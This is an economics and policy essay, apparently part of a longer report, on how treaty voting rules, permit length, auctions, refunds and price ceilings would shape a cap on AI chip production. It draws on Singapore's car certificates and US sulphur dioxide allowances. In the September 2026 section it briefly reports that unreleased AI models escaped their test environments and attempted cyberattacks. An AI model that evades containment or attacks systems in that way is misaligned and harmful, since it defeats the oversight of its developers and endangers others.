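A cap set by international agreement would last until the agreement's members changed it, so the voting rules matter as much as the lobbying. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty has two versions. Scher and colleagues give control to the United States and China, while *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads power more widely. Neither version caps the number of chips made worldwide, but a cap added to either would probably follow that version's rules.

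| | Scher and colleagues | Website version |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | the United States and China at first | 15 countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council |
| Changing a training limit | every council member must agree | majority of the council |
| Amending the treaty | every council member must agree | no member country may object |
| Duration | unlimited | unlimited |

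Under the rules Scher and colleagues propose, either the United States or China could keep the treaty in force by itself. Other members may recommend amendments, but the council need not adopt them. Each country that joined the council would also get a veto, which would make the treaty harder to end. Scher and colleagues intend the veto to resist short-term pressure to weaken the limits, but it would also protect a limit that no longer served any purpose.

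The website version makes it easier to loosen a limit but harder to end the treaty. Eight of the fifteen council members could vote to raise the limit on training runs. A change to the treaty's basic purposes would fail if a single country objected. If 190 countries had joined and each independently had a 99% chance of accepting the change, the chance that none objected would be about 15%. The council would probably raise the limits or grant exemptions until the treaty restricted very little, and the treaty would never be repealed.

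The veto in Scher and colleagues' version could also make a needed limit ineffective. Their draft allows the head of the technical body to tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. If training efficiency triples every year, the limit has to fall by two-thirds every year to keep the same effect. One government could block those reductions, and the treaty would stay in force while protecting less each year. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by also restricting research into better algorithms.

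Both versions of the treaty provide for a review conference every three years. All members may attend, but the treaty continues even if they agree on nothing. Europe's milk quotas, by contrast, lapsed unless ministers voted to extend them.

A country that considers the treaty outdated would gain little by leaving, because withdrawal offers no legal route to making more chips. It may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give twelve months' notice and then surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment. If it later works towards superintelligence, other members may act against it, with military force as a last resort. But these terms would be hard to enforce against a major power. Scher and colleagues mention that in 2019 the United States left a 1987 missile treaty of unlimited duration, citing Russian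 violations.

### The calls to slow down in September 2026

The debate over slowing AI development suggests who might support a chip cap. In September 2026 the leaders of three large American AI companies called for a slower pace, after unreleased models escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe these calls in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* and argue that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They think the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries.

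The companies' interests differ from those of permit holders. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, the prediction error discussed above. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but considers loss an incomplete basis for a limit. One problem is that pretraining loss does not depend on later training, when models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so a developer could make a model more capable without crossing the limit.

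A limit on loss would not weaken as algorithms improved, because it applies to what a model can do rather than to the chips that trained it. It would also create no permits that anyone could buy or borrow against. The leading developers would have to wait at the limit while competitors caught up, so they would have a commercial reason to want it raised, unlike the incumbents in Tullock's trap, who have a reason to defend the restriction.

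A company that supports slower AI development may not support making chips scarce. Anthropic's chief executive joined calls for a slowdown, yet the company's spending on computing power has been quadrupling each year, and its research was speeding up in the months that METR studied. Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers coordinate, and Nesov mentions a large training run that the company has postponed to January 2027. This suggests that Anthropic would accept a rule that applied to everyone but is reluctant to slow down much alone. Companies like this might support limits on training and still oppose a cap that doubled the price of chips.

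China could make a cap harder to repeal. If the United States had to offer China a larger share of production than it would win in an open market, China would have a reason to keep the cap. Under the voting rule of Scher and colleagues, it could do so by refusing to agree to repeal. A cap that froze America's lead would give the United States the same reason to keep it, but if Goldstein and Salib are right, China would never sign such an agreement.

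### Permit holders as a safeguard

A government might also lift a cap too early. Large chip buyers would press for repeal from the start, and a few years without an accident could persuade voters that the danger was exaggerated. Permit holders would then be useful allies for people worried about safety, because they could fund a long campaign to keep the cap. Some health campaigners defended American tobacco quotas for a similar reason.

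But permit holders want the cap that earns them the most money, which may not be the safest one. The table extends the earlier example, in which competing makers can produce a chip for $30,000. It assumes that each 1% rise in price reduces sales by about 1.5%.

| Chips allowed each year | Price of a chip | Total scarcity rent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $30,000 | none |
| 7 million | $38,000 | $56 billion |
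| 3.5 million | $60,000 | $105 billion |
| 2 million | $87,000 | $114 billion |
| 1 million | $137,000 | $107 billion |
| None | no new chips | none |

If the government doubled a cap of 3.5 million chips, permit holders would lose almost half of their income, so they would resist no matter how safe the extra chips were. They might accept a reduction to 2 million if the government shrank every permit in proportion, because the total rent would rise. They would fight a complete halt to production even in an emergency, because their permits would earn nothing while it lasted.

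Permit holders would also have reason to oppose other safety rules. A ban on large training runs would reduce demand for chips and lower the price of a permit. Holders could therefore defend the limit on production while lobbying against the limit on training, even if the training limit did more to prevent a disaster. Inspections would suit them better, because inspectors looking for secret training runs would also find unlicensed chips.

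The alliance would be least useful if better software had made the cap ineffective. People worried about safety would want to replace it with a rule that worked, while permit holders would want to keep it and could point to the remaining danger as a reason. Legislators would learn little from the holders' opposition to repeal, because they would oppose it just as strongly after the danger had passed.

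Permit holders are still useful allies if early repeal is the main risk and no other group can resist it. A rule that requires both the United States and China to agree before a limit is loosened offers similar protection without giving private investors $1 trillion to lose if the cap is lifted. That rule would fail if both governments wanted to race, which is when permit holders would be most useful.

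## Rules that make a cap easier to lift

Permit holders in the chip example would lose about $1 trillion if the cap were repealed, because their permits are permanent. A government could avoid much of this loss by writing different rules before issuing any permits. Singapore's car quota is the best evidence of how a cap works when permits expire.

### Singapore's ten-year certificates

Since 1990, anyone registering a new car in Singapore has needed a Certificate of Entitlement, which the government auctions in limited numbers to control congestion. Koh (2004), in *Congestion Control and Vehicle Ownership Restriction*, explains that a certificate allows a vehicle on the road for ten years. The owner must then give up the vehicle or renew the certificate for five or ten years, at the average auction price of the previous three months. An owner who gives up the car early gets back the unused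 share of the certificate's price.

The scheme resembles a chip cap because it limits a capital good that wears out, and the scarcity value falls as the car ages. A certificate that cost S$130,100 loses about S$13,000 in value a year, so it is worth about S$39,000 after seven years and nothing after ten.

Every winner in an auction pays the same price, one dollar above the highest losing bid, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Impact of Marginal Bidders in COE Auctions Disproportionately Influencing Clearing Prices* (2026). At first, buyers could resell certificates, and car dealers hoarded them by paying people to bid on their behalf. The price reached S$100,000 in 1994, about as much as a luxury car, and the government banned most transfers. Dealers partly evaded the ban by registering cars before they had customers and selling them as almost new. Koh also reports that replacing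 sealed bids with open online bidding, from 2001, led people to bid less aggressively.

New certificates normally replace vehicles that leave the road, and the government has allowed no growth in the number of cars since 2018. But in October 2024 it promised up to 20,000 extra certificates over several years, starting in February 2025. LTA's *Injection of Additional COE Quota with Reduced Usage & ERP 2.0 Transition* (2024) gives two reasons. Total mileage fell by about 6% between 2019 and 2023, and a new satellite-based road toll gave the government another way to control congestion. The government had added 10,500 certificates between 1997 and 2003 for a similar reason, after introducing electronic tolls.

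In the Ministry of Transport's *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Chee Hong Tat to Parliamentary Questions* (2024), members of parliament asked about congestion, prices and electric cars, but none asked about owners whose certificates might lose value. One likely reason is that most owners expect to buy again. In the first three quarters of 2025, about four in five car certificates awarded to private buyers went to people who already held one, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Breakdown of New COE Registrations Awarded to Existing Holders* (2025). A lower certificate price would reduce the resale value of their present car but also make their next one cheaper.

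The extra certificates were a mild test because they equalled only 2% of all vehicles and prices rose again before most owners could have lost much. The table combines the ministry's averages with auction prices from LTA's *COE Bidding Results 2026* (2026) and Hamzah's *Most COE prices fall; Cat A COE is down 6.4%* (2026).

| Date | Smaller cars | Larger cars |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 (three-month average) | S$102,584 | S$138,094 |
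| November 2024 (three-month average) | S$98,317 | S$109,698 |
| Early April 2026 | S$118,000 | S$121,000 |
| 4 November 2026 | S$139,001 | S$132,334 |
| 18 November 2026 | S$130,100 | S$125,600 |

The price for smaller cars reached a record even though supply had grown by 29.4% in the year to October 2025, according to a Straits Times article on Magzter (2025). The Ministry of Transport's *Reasons for Continued Increase in COE Premiums* (2026) attributes the high prices to strong demand, which was probably due to electric cars becoming cheaper. It also notes that supply for smaller cars began to shrink after late 2025.

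The government's proposal to merge the two car categories and charge buyers of expensive cars more may become a harder test. Dealers and analysts expect it to lower the resale value of some mass-market cars, according to CNA's *Proposed COE changes could reshape Singapore's used car market, say dealers* (2026).

The government earns a lot from the cap. *COE quota* (Wong, 2026) puts the supply for November 2026 to January 2027 at 7,134 certificates for smaller cars and 5,707 for larger ones. At the prices of 18 November, they would bring in about S$1.6 billion in three months. The money goes into general funds, so households would not lose a payment if the cap ended, as they would under Plan A's dividend. Expiring certificates have made the cap easier to adjust, but it is now 36 years old and nothing suggests that Singapore is about to abolish it.

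### How long a chip permit should last

Suppose again that a permit to make one chip a year earns $30,000 a year. Buyers discount future income at 10%, which covers interest and the risk of repeal. The last column assumes 3.5 million permits, with an equal share expiring each year.

| Length of permit | Price of a new permit | Value of all permits |
|---|---|---|
| One year | $27,000 | $95 billion |
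| Three years | $75,000 | $180 billion |
| Five years | $114,000 | $254 billion |
| Ten years | $184,000 | $405 billion |
| Permanent | $300,000 | $1,050 billion |

Three-year permits would therefore reduce what permit holders could lose by more than four-fifths, although they would not protect the owners of existing chips.

These prices assume that buyers do not expect free renewal. A 90% chance of free renewal every three years would raise the price of a three-year permit to about $230,000. Buyers would have good reason to expect renewal, since Europe repeatedly extended its milk quotas.

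Singapore's renewal rule deals with this problem better than a firm promise would. Owners who want to keep their cars after their certificates expire must pay roughly what a new certificate costs, so the option to renew is worth little in advance. A chip law could likewise require the government to auction every expiring permit, with no preference for its previous holder. A later legislature could still change that law, but it would have to give away billions of dollars in public revenue.

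Short permits could also discourage companies from building factories. Suppose $10,000 of the $30,000 cost of a chip pays for the factory, and the rest pays for materials, labour and power. Once the factory exists, its owner would rather sell chips for anything above $20,000 than leave it idle. Suppose also that the industry can make 5 million chips, but the government issues only 3.5 million one-year permits. The chips sell for $60,000, so factory owners will bid up to $40,000 for a permit. That leaves them $20,000 per chip, which covers materials, labour and power but none of the cost of the factory.

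Companies that foresee this will build less. A company that bought a ten-year permit before starting construction would know its costs in advance but have much more to lose from repeal. A safety cap is partly meant to reduce construction, but less construction would also keep chips expensive for longer after the cap ended. A three-to-five-year permit seems a reasonable compromise, particularly if the government sells some permits a few years before companies can use them.

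### Auctions and free permits

An auction of permanent permits would give the treasury the $300,000 windfall on each one, but holders would still have as much to lose from repeal. To make the cap easier to lift, the government would need to auction short-term permits.

Even so, many leading carbon markets give permits away free to keep companies from moving to countries with looser rules, as Bornstein and Bedi note. That reason would be weaker for a chip cap that covered all the main producing countries, because chipmakers would have few places to go. A better reason for free permits is that a dominant chipmaker could lose from a cap even with them, and would fight harder against the cap if it also had to buy its permits.

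The government could reduce the free share gradually, as in the grandfathering that Bornstein and Bedi describe. If each company's free allocation shrank by 20% a year, the right to one permit and its successors would be worth $30,000 / (0.10 + 0.20), or $100,000. Existing companies would get a third of the full windfall, and after ten years they would be buying about nine-tenths of their original allocation at auction. The European Union made a more abrupt change in 2013, when it stopped giving free carbon allowances to most power companies, which had been raising electricity prices as if they had paid for the allowances.

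Auctions favour richer bidders. Some observers in Singapore complained that small car distributors could not afford to compete for certificates, and Koh notes that the trade became more concentrated between 1998 and 2002. A rich AI developer might buy chip permits partly to keep them from its rivals, so an auction would need a limit on how many one buyer could hold.

### Allowances that are not property

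In 1990, Congress created a market in allowances to emit sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. It eventually capped power plants' allowances at about 8.9 million tons a year, most of them given out free based on past fuel use. Under the U.S. Code's *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units* (2021), an allowance is a limited authorization to emit, not a property right, and the United States can limit or end it. Holders therefore have little basis for claiming compensation if it does.

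In 2005 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule that would have required many plants to surrender more than one allowance for each ton they emitted. The price of an allowance rose from less than $200 a few years earlier to about $1,600 by the end of that year. In 2008 a federal appeals court found the rule unlawful, partly because the EPA had no authority to withdraw allowances that Congress had created. In 2010 the EPA proposed a replacement rule under which plants would need new allowances and could not use the old ones to comply. At the agency's yearly auctions, the price of the old allowances fell from about $36 in 2010 to $2 in 2011 and less than $1 in 2012.

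The old cap stayed in force, but the new rule required much deeper cuts, so almost nobody needed the old allowances. If better software made a chip cap ineffective and a government had to introduce a different limit, it would want something close to this, because it wouldn't have to buy anyone out. Companies that had cut pollution early and saved their allowances bore part of the cost, so others may hesitate to do the same under the next scheme.

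A chip law should include similar wording, because it is easy to add and works with any other rule. The law should also name the body that may cancel permits, since the 2008 ruling shows that a power reserved for the United States does not automatically belong to an agency. At 5% interest, if the wording raised buyers' estimate of the yearly risk of uncompensated repeal from 5% to 15%, the price of a permanent permit would fall from $300,000 to $150,000. But the wording would remove only the holders' legal claim to compensation. They could still lobby, and they might persuade legislators to pay compensation that no court would have ordered.

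### Increases announced in advance

Buyers pay less for a permit if they expect the government to issue many more. In Singapore, where car buyers need a certificate of entitlement, the prospect of fewer permits drove prices up. *The COE Story* (2016), in The Sunday Times, describes how certificate prices soared in January 2010, before an expected cut in supply, and how news of a further cut that December set off panic bidding.

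Suppose a chip cap starts at 3.5 million a year and the government promises to raise it by 20% annually. With the demand assumed earlier, the price of a chip would fall from $60,000 in the first year to about $47,000 in the third and $33,000 in the sixth. In the seventh year the cap would exceed the 10 million chips that people want at $30,000, so it would no longer restrict anyone. A permanent permit to make one chip a year would sell for about $74,000, almost the same price as a three-year permit.

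Announcing increases in advance would require the government to promise more chips before it knew whether they were safe. If it kept the power to suspend the increases, permit holders would lobby hard for a suspension, because it could raise the value of a permit from $74,000 towards $300,000. Announced increases therefore suit a government that has already decided to end a cap, as Europe had when it enlarged its milk quotas each year. They would be a poor way to begin a cap whose end date depends on research that nobody has done yet.

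### A ceiling that releases more permits

Some carbon markets issue extra allowances when the price gets too high. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, run by a group of north-eastern American states, keeps a reserve for this purpose. It sold 5 million extra allowances in March 2014, when the price reached $4, and another 10 million in September 2015 at about $6. California went further in 2021 by setting a ceiling price, initially $65 a ton, at which it promised to sell companies as many allowances as they needed to comply. Ontario's price ceiling on milk quota, by contrast, did not increase the amount of quota available.

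A ceiling on permit prices limits capitalization directly. If the government sold unlimited one-year chip permits for $10,000 each, no permit could earn more than $10,000 a year, and a permanent one would be worth at most $100,000. But chips would then cost $40,000, and buyers would want about 6.5 million of them, nearly twice the cap, so the cap would become a tax. If demand for AI surged, production would rise too, perhaps just when the danger was greatest.

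A limited reserve would protect the cap but lower the price only slightly. An extra 350,000 permits, a tenth of the total, would reduce the price of a chip from about $60,000 to $57,000. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a fixed quantity works better than a fixed price when harm rises steeply with each additional unit. People who want a chip cap usually fear that kind of harm, so releasing unlimited permits would defeat the cap's purpose. A small reserve could still help during a brief shortage, such as one caused by a factory fire.

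### Refunds and a buyout fund

Congress made tobacco manufacturers pay for the quota buyout only when it ended the programme. A chip law could collect the money from the start by putting part of each permit's price into a fund to compensate permit holders when the cap is lifted. The closest precedents use fees to pay for shrinking an industry. In 2003 the US government bought out 91 trawlers off the Pacific coast for $46 million, and the remaining boats had to repay about $36 million through a fee on their catch.

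A fund for permanent chip permits would grow slowly. A fee of $10,000 a year, earning 5% interest, would produce about $126,000 per permit after ten years. The fee would lower the permit's price from $300,000 to $200,000, so the fund would cover less than two-thirds of the holder's loss. If the law guaranteed holders the full market price, the guarantee would raise that price, as it would for the taxi permits.

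Short permits would keep refunds manageable if the government repealed the cap. Suppose it promised, as Singapore does, to refund the unused part of what a holder had paid. After one year, the refund on a three-year permit that cost $75,000 would be $50,000, and the remaining two years of rent would be worth about $52,000. The holder would therefore have little reason to oppose repeal and none to seek it. If a third of the permits expired each year, total refunds could never exceed about $175 billion, or roughly two years' auction revenue. The guarantee would also raise bids, to at most $82,000 if half of the 10% discount rate reflected bidders' fear of repeal.

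If demand for chips collapsed, the refund could exceed what permits were worth, and holders might press for repeal while the cap still served its purpose. A government could prevent this by refunding either the unused part of the purchase price or the recent auction price, whichever was lower. It would also need to keep the money where ministers could not spend it, since an empty fund would give them a new reason to keep the cap.

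Bornstein and Bedi mention a related idea, a deposit that an AI company gets back with interest if its model causes no safety problems within a set time. Repayment would depend on the company's own conduct, whereas a refund at repeal would depend on a government's decision about the whole industry.

### Whether an easily lifted cap is a weak commitment

All these rules make repeal easier, which could make a cap less believable. A chipmaker that expects repeal within three years may prepare factories for it. AI developers may wait for cheap chips instead of learning to work safely with fewer. A foreign government may also hesitate to restrain its own industry if its partner could easily abandon the agreement. On this view, angry permit holders with a trillion dollars at stake are useful because their presence shows that the government means to keep the cap.

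But a cap can outlast any individual permit, as Singapore's has. A legislature could limit permits to three years and still require a large majority, or the agreement of several countries, to raise the cap. Short permits leave holders with little to lose from repeal, which doesn't make that vote easier to win but does make it more likely to be decided on safety, since fewer people have money at stake.

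The vote could also depend on evidence. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel meet regularly to revise limits on training computation. The panel would run a broad set of tests of what models can do, and adjust the limit when a model reached a given score with less computation than earlier ones needed. They want a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. They also want regulators to act quickly, and point out that the European Commission can update the computation thresholds in the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval.

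This method is better suited to tightening a limit than lifting one. A test can show that a model has become more capable, but Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that tests for dangerous abilities miss kinds of failure nobody has thought of. Singapore had an easier task when it issued its extra certificates, because it could measure the traffic its cap was meant to control. A panel judging a chip cap would have to rely on less direct evidence, such as whether developers could reliably detect faults outside testers had planted in their models.

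The law would also have to specify what happens if the panel cannot agree. Companies that wanted cheap chips would have a reason to cause a deadlock if the cap then lapsed, and so would permit holders if it continued with permanent permits. A safer default would keep the cap at the same level and auction one-year permits until the panel reached a decision, so that nobody gained a larger stake in prolonging the delay.

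Short permits would also let a government loosen a cap cautiously. It could issue 500,000 extra one-year permits, watch what developers did with the chips, and issue no extra permits the next year if the results were bad. With permanent permits, it would have to buy the extra ones back or cancel them over their owners' opposition. But the chips would remain in use for about five years, so the government would have to monitor the additional computing power long after the extra permits expired.
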